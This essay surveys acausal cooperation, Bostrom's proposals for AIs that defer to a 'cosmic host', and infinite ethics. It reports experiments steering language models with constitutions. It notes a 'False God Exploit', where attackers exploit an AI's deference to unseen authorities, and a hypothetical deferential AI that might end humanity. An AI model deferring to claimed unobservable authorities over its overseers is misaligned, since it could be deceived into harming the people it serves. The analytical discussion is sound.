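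Nguyen and Aldred conclude that people should try hard to ensure that powerful AIs engage in ECL. A commenter replied that decision theory has too many unsolved problems for humans to choose which theory an AI uses in such important decisions. The commenter thought it would be safer to make AIs good at philosophy and let them work out the theory first.

### Universes that specialise

*Universes can specialize* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) discusses what this cooperation would mean for the galaxies our descendants might settle. It proposes that each universe produce whatever it has a comparative advantage in, whether or not its own inhabitants want it. The table gives an example with two universes, each with one galaxy to use.

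| | Universe 1 | Universe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the galaxy can produce | 1 widget or 3 diamonds | 12 widgets or 6 diamonds |
| What the inhabitants want | Widgets | Diamonds |
| What they get by acting alone | 1 widget | 6 diamonds |
| What they get by specialising | 3 widgets | 7.5 diamonds |

Universe 2 is better at making both widgets and diamonds, but universe 1 gives up only a third of a widget for each diamond, while universe 2 gives up two. Universe 1 therefore makes only diamonds. Universe 2 makes three widgets with a quarter of its galaxy and four and a half diamonds with the rest, and both groups end up with more of what they want.

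Agents with linear utility had nothing to gain from sharing in the bargain between aligned and misaligned AIs in different branches, but they gain a great deal from cooperation between universes that differ in what they can make. Large gains require a stronger assumption about physics, namely that there are universes with different laws, because distant regions with the same laws and elements would need similar resources to make the same things. Stein-Perlman considers universes that may not even contain atoms, and he expects our descendants to learn about them by simulation.

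One reader couldn't see how anyone benefits from goods they never receive. The inhabitants of universe 1 gain only if they care how many widgets exist anywhere, rather than how many they own. Stein-Perlman accepts this condition and says he cares about other universes. He also concedes that the comparison with a market isn't quite right, since the agents might adopt a common utility function instead of trading.

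Specialisation could be less extreme than he suggests. Emery Cooper, who also works on ECL, expects some goods to satisfy several value systems at once. Many agents may want communities of complex minds, for example, and a single community could give most of them much of what they want.

### Is there a fact about how strongly two agents are correlated?

One objection to ECL is that correlations between decisions may be subjective. Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's code but can't fully predict each other. Alice is considering a public commitment to cooperate. From patterns she has seen in other programs, she concludes that Bob would respond badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob expected her to commit and would have responded well, so both lose the benefits of cooperation.

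Alice can't learn from this episode that she was wrong, because her prediction was about what Bob would do if she made the commitment, and she never made it. Agents who are badly wrong about mathematics or about each other's actual choices will eventually find out, because they can check those beliefs, but they can't check what would have followed from a choice they didn't make. Two highly intelligent agents could therefore agree on every testable fact and still disagree permanently about how strongly their decisions are correlated.

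Talking wouldn't necessarily help, because Bob also has to interpret what Alice's messages imply about choices she hasn't made. Occasional experiments might reveal that cooperation works, but a random defection could also destroy existing cooperation. With unreachable civilisations, there is no feedback even about choices actually made.

ECL remains coherent despite this, because an evidential decision theorist who believes that her cooperation is evidence of cooperation elsewhere still has a reason to cooperate. But it does weaken the hope that everyone will be better off as a result. The benefits arrive only if distant agents judge the correlations in much the same way, and Treutlein's equilibria rest on the assumption that the players share their beliefs.

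### Correlation with agents who share our values

The suffering reducer needed a correlation with the art lovers at least a third as strong as with her own side. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that real agents meet such conditions. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents can plausibly expect to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He considers this a key reason to doubt that ECL should guide the actions of humans and early AIs, and probably of advanced superintelligences too.

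If two groups are equally common, and an agent's choices correlate 100 times as strongly with those of its own group as with those of the other, cooperating is worthwhile only when each group can do more than 100 times as much for the other's values as for its own. Some opportunities may be that good, but not enough to make evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) a general guide to action.

Finnveden had considered a similar worry. The argument for ECL is nearly the same whatever a person's values, which suggests that people with different values should respond to it alike. But a decision may be most informative about agents in very similar circumstances, and those circumstances may include shared values. His guess of at least 10% is a compromise between these considerations.

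A related problem is that distant agents have completely different options from ours. An art lover elsewhere, for example, doesn't face our choice between two research grants. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that all agents could make the same abstract commitment, to do their best from now on for the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. If agents with different values are in similar positions when they consider this commitment, it doesn't matter that they will later carry it out differently.

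A reader doubted that people can make such a commitment. Suppose someone resolves today to help other value systems and in ten years finds a chance to do so at some sacrifice. She will have to decide again, and that decision will be evidence mainly about agents who face a similar choice at that point. If she helps, this doesn't show that her earlier resolution was binding. The reply from Nguyen and Aldred is therefore more convincing for an AI that can rewrite its own code than for a human. They also mention an unpublished argument that the differences in options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant, though their best guess is that these differences only reduce its value.

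### Guessing what distant agents want

Even a strong correlation is useless to someone who doesn't know what the other agents value. Suppose a suffering reducer can produce either one unit of value for her own cause or three for another group, but the three only if she guesses that group's values correctly. With a 30% chance of being right, she produces 0.9 units for the other group on average. If everyone guesses equally badly, cooperating is worse than acting alone.

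Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. An AI that understood all of them except our dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect experience for ever, which we would consider almost worthless. Alien values may be just as easy to get wrong.

Oesterheld answers that people help one another every day without a full description of anyone's values, and that studying evolution can provide clues about what other species want. Finnveden keeps to very general guesses, such as that aliens prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbours to aggressive ones. These guesses are plausible but support only equally general advice.

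In a 2023 forum post, Jim Buhler accepts that ECL is right in theory but argues that it shouldn't change anyone's priorities in practice. It would do so only if a person's choices were correlated with those of agents with different values, if she could find out what those values were and how common each was, and if she knew how to promote them. He focuses on the need to find out the values.

Buhler compares agents who decide alike to animals that look and behave alike, which are usually related. Similar decisions probably also come from a shared origin, such as the same genes or experiences, and a shared origin produces similar values. The match is fragile, because a person's response to an argument can depend on their mood or on who presents it. A woman's decision after lunch is more likely to match the one she would have made before lunch than the decision of a random alien who has heard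 of ECL. Buhler concludes that the agents who match us either share our values, which leaves nothing to trade, or have values we can't predict. Trying to help them is more likely to waste resources than to produce a gain from the exchange.

The point about mood is a minor objection by itself. If moods and accidents weaken all correlations equally, the ratio between them stays the same, and in a large enough world only the ratio matters. The point about shared origins is more serious because it suggests that the ratio is low. Buhler supports it with an analogy rather than a measurement, and he has since written that the post may not reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better. But Oesterheld and Finnveden have no measurement that counters it.

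Nguyen and Aldred recommend working out the details later. For now, they favour actions that probably help a broad range of agents without sacrificing much of what we value, such as making AIs cooperative. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty about what aliens want, and it avoids serious mistakes. But people already have good reasons to avoid building spiteful AIs, so the advice largely supports Buhler's claim that ECL changes little in practice.

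One objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is that our influence on distant agents might have strange and unpredictable effects that outweigh everything else. One reply is that our choices would have these effects whether or not we think about them, so ignoring ECL doesn't avoid the problem.

They also argue that waiting has risks. If a misaligned AI takes over, or if whoever controls an aligned one forbids it to consider such questions, humanity may never get another chance to take part. This is urgent only if what people do in the next few years affects later views on decision theory. If every sufficiently intelligent AI would reach the same conclusions by itself, there is no hurry.

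The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the research on ECL took place, says in its *Overview* of the topic that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

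## Designing an AI to follow the norms of other civilisations

Cooperating with distant civilisations requires guessing what they value, which humans are badly placed to do. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, might do it much better. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) proposed building an AI that gives superintelligences elsewhere some say in what it does. Bostrom went further in a 2024 draft, arguing that powerful beings elsewhere may share norms and that we have reason to build AI that respects those norms.

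### The Hail Mary approach

Some goals are easy to program but no use to us, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Others would probably lead to a good future, but nobody knows how to program them. Bostrom's example is humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer.

The Hail Mary approach, named after a long and desperate pass in American football, is a fallback in case superintelligence arrives before anyone works out how to give an AI human values. The AI's goal is to follow the lead of superintelligences elsewhere in the universe or multiverse. If some of them have values close to ours, the result could be far better than that of a failed attempt to program human values, which might waste the future.

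In the original version, the AI copies whatever it believes alien superintelligences build. It won't know every detail, so it needs a measure of what counts as a close copy. We consider a large person more similar to a small person than to a cylinder of the large person's size and mass, but by a crude physical measure, the cylinder might be closer. The programmers would also have to define space, time and matter.

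Alternatively, the AI could imagine asking an alien superintelligence for instructions. It would work out how the alien would respond to a message describing our AI and requesting a program for it to run. The alien might respond with a program that carries out the wishes of the civilisation that built the alien, or with one that serves only the alien itself. This avoids the copying problem, but the AI has to find superintelligent agents in its own model of the world and calculate how they would react to a message they never receive.

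In a simpler variant, the AI searches its model of the world for "beacons" that alien superintelligences have actually built for AIs like it. But the builders would know little about us, so they might be unable to help the particular people alive on Earth.

Instructions from one alien might be terrible, so Bostrom would combine instructions from many. Each alien would specify an AI, and these AIs would negotiate in sealed compartments until they agreed on a program to run in the outside world. Only superintelligences that arose independently should take part, so that aliens can't gain more votes by copying themselves.

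### Value porosity

Bostrom's new idea in 2014 was to use acausal trade by giving an AI a porous value, one that covers a huge region of space but leaves nearly all of it free for other uses. For example, the AI might want at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region tens of billions of light-years across. A cookie is something that takes very few resources to make, such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI can't make cookies in other Hubble volumes, so it has a reason to trade with superintelligences that can, giving them some influence over what it does in exchange for cookies.

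In the bargains between branches, a misaligned AI spared people only if it got more of what it already wanted. An AI with a porous value also wants something that only others can provide. The aliens also don't need to know who lives on Earth, because they can use their influence to make our AI help whoever lives here.

Designers can add a porous value to whatever main goal they manage to program:

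U = U<sub>1</sub>(1 + γU<sub>2</sub>) + εU<sub>2</sub>

Here U<sub>1</sub> is the AI's score on its main goal, and U<sub>2</sub> is the share of alien AIs that have made a cookie. The number γ sets how much cookies matter, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in them when U<sub>1</sub> is zero. (If U<sub>1</sub> is negative, the bracket changes to 1 + γ − γU<sub>2</sub>, so that more cookies still raise the total.)

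Suppose the main goal goes wrong and counts only paperclips. The AI controls 100 billion galaxies, and γ is 0.1. If trade raises U<sub>2</sub> by one percentage point, the bracket grows by about a thousandth, so the AI will give up to 100 million galaxies in exchange. (Bostrom gives a billion, which seems to be an error.) Bostrom then assumes that the aliens capture only 1% of this surplus, that 1% of them care about humans, and that this concern carries 1% of the weight in their decisions. Humanity still gets a millionth of the surplus, which is 100 galaxies, or 1,000 on his figure.

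The example assumes that the other aliens are indifferent to us on balance. If another 1% wanted humans to suffer, they could buy galaxies for that purpose on the same terms.

Bostrom also considered making the AI value things more the earlier they exist, so that it would want to trade with AIs older than itself. But at a rate of 1% a year, something made 10,000 years earlier counts for about 10<sup>43</sup> times as much, so the AI might become obsessed with far-fetched scenarios in which it can influence the very early universe.

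### Cookies, filters and free riders

The cookie must be easy for us to define and for a superintelligence to guess, but too obscure for a civilisation at our level to guess, because such a civilisation couldn't keep its side of the bargain. It should also be something that superintelligences wouldn't otherwise make. A superintelligence needn't guess right the first time, because if a cookie takes no more resources than a floppy disk, it could easily make a septillion (10<sup>24</sup>) different ones.

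The human genome would not work as a cookie for limiting trade to AIs from human-like civilisations. In a small universe, nobody else has our DNA. A universe large enough to contain other species with our DNA also contains vast numbers of species with different DNA, whose AIs seek cookies based on their own genomes. An alien AI could make almost any genome file and expect some young AI to seek it, so the cookie would no longer select civilisations like ours.

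How cookies are counted also matters. Suppose U<sub>2</sub> is the share of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, and only one volume in 10<sup>200</sup> contains a superintelligence. Trade can then raise U<sub>2</sub> by at most 10<sup>−200</sup>, so our AI will ignore it. Counting the share of superintelligences that make cookies avoids this problem but rewards them for copying themselves. In the worst case, they would waste as many resources competing for influence as the influence was worth.

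Bostrom's remedy is to filter superintelligences with a test simple enough to program. Selecting only those that originated independently removes the reward for making copies, but a superintelligence could still gain by preventing rivals from arising.

We could also try to filter for superintelligences that are friendly to humans. Friendliness is too hard to define in code, so the filter would have to use a trait that correlates with it. For example, if AIs modelled on brains were usually friendlier than AIs produced by simulated evolution, our AI could count cookies only from the brain-based ones. Bostrom doesn't claim that they are friendlier, and any such filter would be a guess because nobody has observed an alien AI.

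A very large world creates a further problem, because if too many superintelligences make cookies, each one's share of the influence shrinks until it is worth no more than the cookie. Bostrom would therefore count only a fixed number of the nearest superintelligences. If many young AIs want cookies, the one our AI wants may also exist anyway, and our AI can get it without giving anything in return. To prevent this free riding, he would count only cookies made specifically to trade with our AI.

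These repairs weaken the case for the approach. It was meant to be easier than programming human values, but it now requires definitions of "superintelligence", "independent origin" and "made in order to trade with us". Doubts about physics are a smaller problem, because if there are no other superintelligences, U<sub>2</sub> can't change and the AI pursues its main goal.

### Utility diversification

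A porous value is one example of utility diversification, which means giving an AI a mixture of plausible values instead of relying on one. If human values need few resources, it matters more that the AI gives them some weight than that it excludes other values.

Suppose designers have five candidate descriptions of human values and no idea which is right. If they pick one at random, they have a 20% chance of a perfect result. If the AI instead divides its resources equally among all five, the right one is certain to get a fifth of them. As in the bargain between branches, the guaranteed share is better if utility is concave and no better if it is linear.

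Even linear values can benefit if one thing satisfies two descriptions. Bostrom imagines that only duck-like things have value, but that designers can't tell whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. An AI that pursues both traits may find a design that does well on each.

The mixture of goals must not include any harmful ones. Giving 1% of the weight to a harmless but worthless goal wastes about 1% of the resources, but if that goal were to cause suffering, the AI could fill a billion of 100 billion galaxies with it.

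### The argument for respecting a cosmic host

Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever being or beings have preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale of everything that exists. His argument has five premises:

1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. It may care about what happens in places it doesn't control, including our part of the universe.
3. Its members may share norms.
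4. If they do, we have both prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
5. A superintelligence could discover and follow the norms much better than we can.

He concludes that we should try to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates widely, respects the host's norms, and doesn't insist on getting its own way.

The host could include people running a simulation of us, distant civilisations in a large universe, inhabitants of other universes, gods, or superintelligences that humans create later. Someone who assigns 20% credence to simulators, 70% to distant advanced civilisations and 5% to gods, and treats these as independent, has 77% credence that at least one exists.

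The many-worlds interpretation can raise the probability that we are simulated. Suppose a quantum coin decides whether someone runs 1,000 simulations of our history or none. If only one result occurs, the probability that we are simulated is about 50% under the self-sampling assumption. If both occur, as many-worlds implies, simulated histories outnumber real ones by 500 to 1, counted by branch weight, and the probability is 99.8%. But the expected number of simulated histories is 500 in both cases, so a person who adds up value across branches has no reason to act differently if many-worlds is true.

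A host might be unable to reach us, or might choose not to intervene. Bostrom compares the second case to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but refuse to use a drug that would guarantee it. The host could still influence us indirectly if a superintelligence here worked out what the host wants and took it into account, perhaps because the host treats civilisations according to how it expects them to behave.

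Respecting the norms is prudent if the host can affect us or things we care about. The moral reasons are less obvious. Morality might partly consist of such norms, or we might owe them the respect that visitors owe the rules of a house. Bostrom also compares the situation to a shared sleeping compartment on a train, where a strong passenger shouldn't close the window if everyone else wants it open. Even if moral truths don't depend on anyone's agreement, the host is likely to know them better than we do.

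Nick Bostrom thinks we can guess some of the norms of the "cosmic host", the beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scales. He says we should avoid harming things on Earth that the host is likely to care about, look for cooperation that benefits everyone, and contribute resources to common purposes. He also thinks we should be modest and willing to learn, and that it isn't for us to decide how much influence we get. The host might allocate votes by person, by civilisation or by joule of energy, or give older civilisations more votes.

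### Do advanced civilisations agree?

A host could consist of simulators, aliens or gods, which makes it more likely that one exists but less likely that its members agree, since they may want different things. Suppose there is a 77% chance that a host exists, and that each later step has a 50% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. Those steps are that its members share norms, that a superintelligence could discover them, and that we should follow them. The whole argument then has about a 10% chance of being right. That may justify small concessions to the host's presumed wishes, but not giving up control of the future.

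Bostrom suggests several ways agreement could arise. Advanced societies might converge on the same values once they have AI advisers and can redesign themselves. Even civilisations at war might want an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. He doesn't treat persistent disagreement on Earth as strong evidence against convergence, because technology will change conditions so much.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a forum analysis, is more sceptical. It considers three ways for norms to form: contact, bargaining over influence, and acausal coordination. Civilisations in contact may wait thousands of years for a reply and may be able to check each other's conduct only near their borders. If one is far stronger than the others, its rules are commands rather than norms. Civilisations that never meet have to predict one another, which is harder the less alike they are.

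Many advanced civilisations may not want influence. They could be hiding from possible attackers, or have shut down for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. If the host is a small minority of advanced civilisations, its preferences have less moral authority, although respecting them may still be prudent.

The analysis also casts doubt on whether alien minds would reason as we do. Dolphins and octopuses are well adapted to their surroundings but have nothing like human technology, so even successful aliens might lack our ideas of bargaining and morality.

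It nevertheless proposes a minimal set of norms that cooperative agents of any kind might accept:

- keep your beliefs accurate
- give some weight to every being that can be harmed
- prevent extreme suffering first
- cooperate with agents whose choices are linked to yours
- avoid irreversible steps

These rules are sensible, but they are also popular among people who write about superintelligence, so their appeal to us is weak evidence that aliens would choose them. A world that satisfied them all might still lack play, friendship and discovery, which many people consider essential to a good future.

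### When the host wants something else

The host's wishes could conflict with human interests. Bostrom expects the conflict to be mild in many cases, because human values seem easy to satisfy. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. An AI with these values would leave plenty for others, so the host might want humans to solve alignment.

But he also says the host might prefer our attempt to fail if failed alignment usually produces AIs with the same goal and such AIs make up most of the host.

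Bostrom's limiting case is a superintelligence that shuts itself down if it concludes the host would prefer it not to exist. Such a deferential AI might also end humanity if it thought the host wanted that, and nobody on Earth could check whether it was right. A safer design would protect people unconditionally and let the host's presumed wishes affect only the use of spare resources. This design is not fully deferential, but it would probably satisfy a host that cares mainly about cooperation.

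### Whether humility favours delay

Bostrom thinks the host would tolerate a wait for better alignment, but would dislike delays that make humanity less likely ever to build superintelligence. The passage of time itself seems comparatively unimportant to him on a cosmic scale, although about 60 million people die each year.

He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety measures, and competition limits how long it can wait. In the other, campaigners win a worldwide moratorium. He thinks the moratorium is more likely to become permanent, because during those six months opposition to AI may harden and the agencies enforcing the ban may gain power.

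This doesn't settle the matter, because a host might fear a hostile superintelligence more than it wants a friendly one. Suppose a long pause lowers the chance that humanity ever builds superintelligence from 95% to 60%, but raises the chance that any superintelligence it builds is a good citizen from 50% to 70%. The overall chance of a good citizen falls from 47.5% to 42%, while the chance of a bad one falls from 47.5% to 18%. A host that dislikes a bad citizen as much as it likes a good one would prefer the pause. The answer depends on how timing affects the AI's character, which Bostrom finds very unclear.

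In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a separate case for speed that leaves out simulations and other "arcane considerations" and counts only the interests of people who already exist. Because they will die anyway without superintelligence, he compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He adds in the forum version that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

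### What language models do when told about the host

If a superintelligence is to discover the norms, how AIs reason about them matters. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), the sequel to the forum analysis, reports experiments on this with language models. The experiments started from a 37-clause "constitution", a statement of principles for an AI, based on an early one from the AI company Anthropic.

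Six simulated delegates proposed amendments to each clause. Five represented schools of ethics, such as Kantian and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the host, according to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*. A language model then combined the amendments into principles for a superintelligence with either a 10% or a 90% credence in the host.

The tested models read one of these constitutions, or none, and then responded to 30 dilemmas that language models had written based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. The options were putting human welfare first, reducing suffering, and following the host. Most tests ran three times.

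Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the host in 18% of its answers. The 90% constitution raised this to 35%, and the 10% constitution lowered it to 3%. OpenAI's GPT models mostly chose to reduce suffering when they had no constitution, and GPT-5.1 followed the host even less often after reading the 90% constitution. The table shows, in percentage points, how the 90% constitution changed the choices of three of Anthropic's Claude models.

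| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Following the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

With only 30 dilemmas, a three-point change is about one dilemma and a 17-point change about five, so the smallest changes could easily be noise.

Another constitution mentioned neither aliens nor simulations, and mainly told models to choose policies that would work well if similar agents adopted them. It moved Gemini 3 Pro towards the host by 25 points, more than the 90% constitution did. The study takes this as a sign that Gemini responds to the decision theory and not just to the cosmic language. But the 90% constitution, unlike this one, also gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. That priority led several models to abandon the host's option in a dilemma where trillions of simulated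 beings suffer. The difference in the two constitutions' effects may therefore have little to do with decision theory.

Better evidence comes from a separate set of questions resembling Newcomb's problem. The 90% constitution shifted answers towards evidential decision theory by 29 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and six points for GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5's answers were thus partly in line with the reasoning behind cosmic cooperation, but it still rarely followed the host.

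In a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be more sympathetic to the host conceded to its critic after about 24 turns. The model also objected that deferring to powerful aliens is different from deferring to simulators and needs a different justification. Gemini raised the danger of a "False God Exploit", in which an attacker takes advantage of an AI's deference to a cosmic authority. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's proposal, because an AI that accepts orders from beings it can't observe may be easy to deceive about what they want.

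When Gemini 3 Pro discussed the 10% constitution with two other models, it twice claimed that the text contained passages that suited a 90% credence, although the others corrected it with quotations. A model that misreads a document it has been given is unreliable on the norms of unseen civilisations, though later models may do better.

The experiments put constitutions in the models' instructions and did not train models on them, so they can't show what a superintelligence designed to respect a host would do. They also lack an important control, a constitution of the same length and style with scrambled reasoning. If the scrambled version moved Gemini just as far towards the host, the decision theory would not explain the result.

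## Comparing actions when total value is infinite

The case for or against quantum coins, bargains between branches and rewards for simulated AIs can rest on expected value, the sum of each outcome's value weighted by its probability. Comparing actions this way requires total value to be finite. If space is infinite and civilisations occur throughout it, there are already infinitely many happy lives, and adding one more leaves their total value unchanged.

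In "Infinite Ethics" (2011), Bostrom called the consequence infinitarian paralysis: anyone who judges acts by that total has no reason to prefer saving a life to taking one. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* quotes Bostrom's verdict that the problem "must be solved, or else aggregative consequentialism must be rejected". (Aggregative consequentialism is the view that the best act is the one that leads to the greatest sum of value.)

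An infinite universe would presumably contain infinitely many bad lives too, and then total value is undefined. Suppose infinitely many people have a wellbeing of +2 and infinitely many have −1. The running total depends on the order in which you count them, even though each order below counts everyone exactly once. If you count one −1 for every +2, the total grows for ever. If you count two, it keeps returning to zero, and if you count three, it falls for ever.

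The problem remains even for someone who has a low credence in an infinite world or rejects utilitarianism. According to *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023), views that give weight to average wellbeing, equality or the worst off face similar difficulties.

### Helping people and rearranging them

Two principles seem obvious when the population is finite. Under the Pareto principle, a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Under the permutation principle, rearranging which people have which levels of wellbeing does not change how good a world is.

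The two principles contradict each other in an infinite population. Suppose people stand in an endless row, each with a wellbeing of +1 or −1, and someone helps person 2.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | … |
| After | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | … |

By the Pareto principle, the second row is better. But rearranging the first row also produces the second. Person 2 takes the +1 of person 3, who takes the +1 of person 5, who takes the +1 of person 7, and so on. Person 4 takes the −1 of person 2, person 6 takes the −1 of person 4, and so on. Because the row is infinite, every level goes to exactly one person. By the permutation principle, the two rows are therefore equally good.

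Most philosophers who work on the problem keep the Pareto principle and allow only rearrangements of finitely many people. Carlsmith is uncomfortable with both keeping and dropping Pareto. Without Pareto, a button that adds infinitely many suffering people to a world that already has infinitely many is harmless, because the distribution is the same. But suppose there is one person for every integer, and each person's wellbeing equals their number. Under Pareto, raising everyone by one unit is an improvement, even though the new world has exactly the same wellbeing levels as the old one.

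The comparison can also depend on whether we count people or times. Carlsmith describes an endless line of immortal people who are all happy at first. Each day, the next person in line becomes sad and stays sad forever. On any day, finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy. Yet each person has a finite number of happy days followed by an eternity of sadness. Carlsmith thinks the people matter more than the days, so he would much rather live in the reverse world, where everyone starts sad and becomes happy.

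### Comparing only where worlds differ

The simplest way to compare two worlds with infinite total value is to add up the differences in value between them instead of totalling each world separately. Suppose a doctor can cure either patient 1 or patients 2 and 3, and infinitely many other people have a wellbeing of 1 whatever she does.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Each other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
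| Cure patients 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cure patient 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The differences add up to +1, so curing two patients is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson report that almost every proposal in the field agrees with this rule.

They extend it to risky choices by comparing each person's chances. Suppose a coin toss that nobody can influence decides whether infinitely many strangers have good lives. One option gives patient 1 a wellbeing of 2 for certain and patient 2 a 50% chance of 2. The other gives patients 1 and 3 a 50% chance of 2 each. The strangers have the same chances either way, so they don't affect the comparison. The first option is better because the patients' expected total wellbeing is 3, compared with 2 under the second.

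This method often gives no answer. For example, if an act makes every odd-numbered person one unit better off and every even-numbered person one unit worse off, the differences are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, and their sum depends on the order in which they are added.

### Summing over expanding regions

Expansionism ranks worlds using positions in space and time. It adds up the value inside a small region around a starting point, then inside a larger one, and so on without end. One world is better than another if, from every starting point, its subtotal eventually exceeds the other's and stays higher.

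Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* illustrates this with two worlds devised by the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. In one, a happy life occurs at every point along an endless line at time 0, and none occur after that. In the other, there are no lives at time 0, but a happy life occurs at every point at times 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever. The table counts the lives within a given distance of one of the points at time 0, treating a unit of time as equal to a unit of space.

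| Radius | Lives in the world with one generation | Lives in the world with endless generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 21 | 148 |
| 100 | 201 | 15,608 |

Both totals are infinite, but the world with endless generations is clearly better under this rule.

The drawback is that positions matter even when nobody notices them. Imagine an endless line of happy planets, 100 light-years apart, that never interact. Carlsmith points out that under expansionism it would be extremely good to pull them slightly closer together. Shrinking the gap to 99 light-years would not benefit the inhabitants, but it would raise the number of happy planets within a given distance, and the increase grows without limit as the distance grows. Once that distance passed about 5 billion light-years, the increase would outweigh adding a million hellish planets, each as bad as a happy one is good.

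Expansionism can also conflict with the Pareto principle for people. *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (Askell 2018) describes two worlds made up of endless islands with four people each. Three people on each island are happy in Balmy, and only one is in Blustery. Expansionism ranks Balmy higher because it has more happiness in any large region. But the same people can live in both worlds, with infinitely many of them better off in Blustery and nobody worse off, so the Pareto principle ranks Blustery higher. This is possible because both worlds have infinitely many happy people. Everyone who is happy in Balmy can be the one happy person on every other island in Blustery, and the happy people on the remaining islands can be people who are unhappy in Balmy.

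### The difficulty from relativity

Distances in space and time also depend on who measures them. In Wilkinson's example, the planet Erid will last for ever and its people will all have equally happy lives. A traveller can pass by or stop to visit. Stopping would slightly disturb Erid's star and set the whole system drifting, but it wouldn't affect anyone's life.

Under simple expansionism, the visit makes the world worse. Suppose that Erid has one birth a year and that the visit would set it moving at a tenth of the speed of light (a tiny speed would give the same ranking). Distance from the visit is measured in both space and time, with a light-year equal to a year. Within a distance of 1,000 years, there are 1,000 births if Erid stays put and about 990 if it moves. The moving planet has fewer because it gets further away in space as well as time, and its clocks run slow for an observer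 at rest.

But the people on the moving planet can regard themselves as at rest, and by their measurements the visit made the world better. No experiment can show who is really at rest. If the ranking depended on the judge's speed, a bad outcome could become good because the judge accelerated, which Wilkinson considers absurd. If a ranking required observers at every speed to agree, there would be no ranking even in this trivial case.

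Wilkinson's solution replaces ordinary distance with the spacetime interval, which all observers measure alike:

s² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² − Δt²

The first three terms are differences in position and the last is the difference in time, in units where the speed of light is 1. With regions based on the size of s², each birth on the moving planet cancels a birth on the stationary one, so the two outcomes are equally good.

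These regions have infinite volume, because they stretch out forever along light rays, so they might contain infinitely many lives. Wilkinson therefore starts the count from a point in the agent's past. Only a finite part of each region then overlaps with the places that a signal from the agent could reach, and the agent's options don't differ anywhere else. He expects a version of this method to work in most realistic curved spacetimes but hasn't proved it. The method makes expansionism compatible with relativity, but it adds up value by place rather than by person, so it still conflicts with Pareto.

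### Discounting

Economists often give less weight to wellbeing the later it occurs. If each generation counts half as much as the one before, an endless series of generations, each with a wellbeing of 1, is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If each has a wellbeing of 2, the series is worth 4. The totals are finite as long as wellbeing grows more slowly than the weights shrink.

An example by the economist Luc Lauwers, which Askell repeats, shows the drawback. People can use a forest sustainably, which gives every generation 0.25 units forever. Or they can hold back for some number of generations, at 0.1 units each, and then cut at full capacity for the same number of generations, at 1 unit each. After that the forest is gone, and every later generation gets nothing.

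Even a discount of 1% per generation favours destroying the forest. Sustainable use has a total discounted value of 25. The total is about 30 if 79 generations hold back and the next 79 cut everything, although this benefits only those 79 and leaves infinitely many later generations without a forest.

Tarsney and Wilkinson add that discounting over time doesn't solve the problem if space is infinite, because infinitely many people may be alive at the same moment. One would have to discount by distance as well. If concern for others halved every 1,000 kilometres, moving an unhappy person 10,000 kilometres away would make their unhappiness count 99.9% less without making them any happier. Few people would accept that, so discounting is the least attractive of the repairs.

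### Ord's infinite numbers

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects to the assumption that all infinite totals are equal. He uses the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that contains many different infinite values. He assigns each endless sum a value based on its running totals. The running totals 1, 2, 3, … define an infinite number called ω (omega), and other sums can be expressed in terms of it.

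| Wellbeing of successive generations | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 1 in generations 1, 4, 9, 16, …, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 2, … | about √ω |

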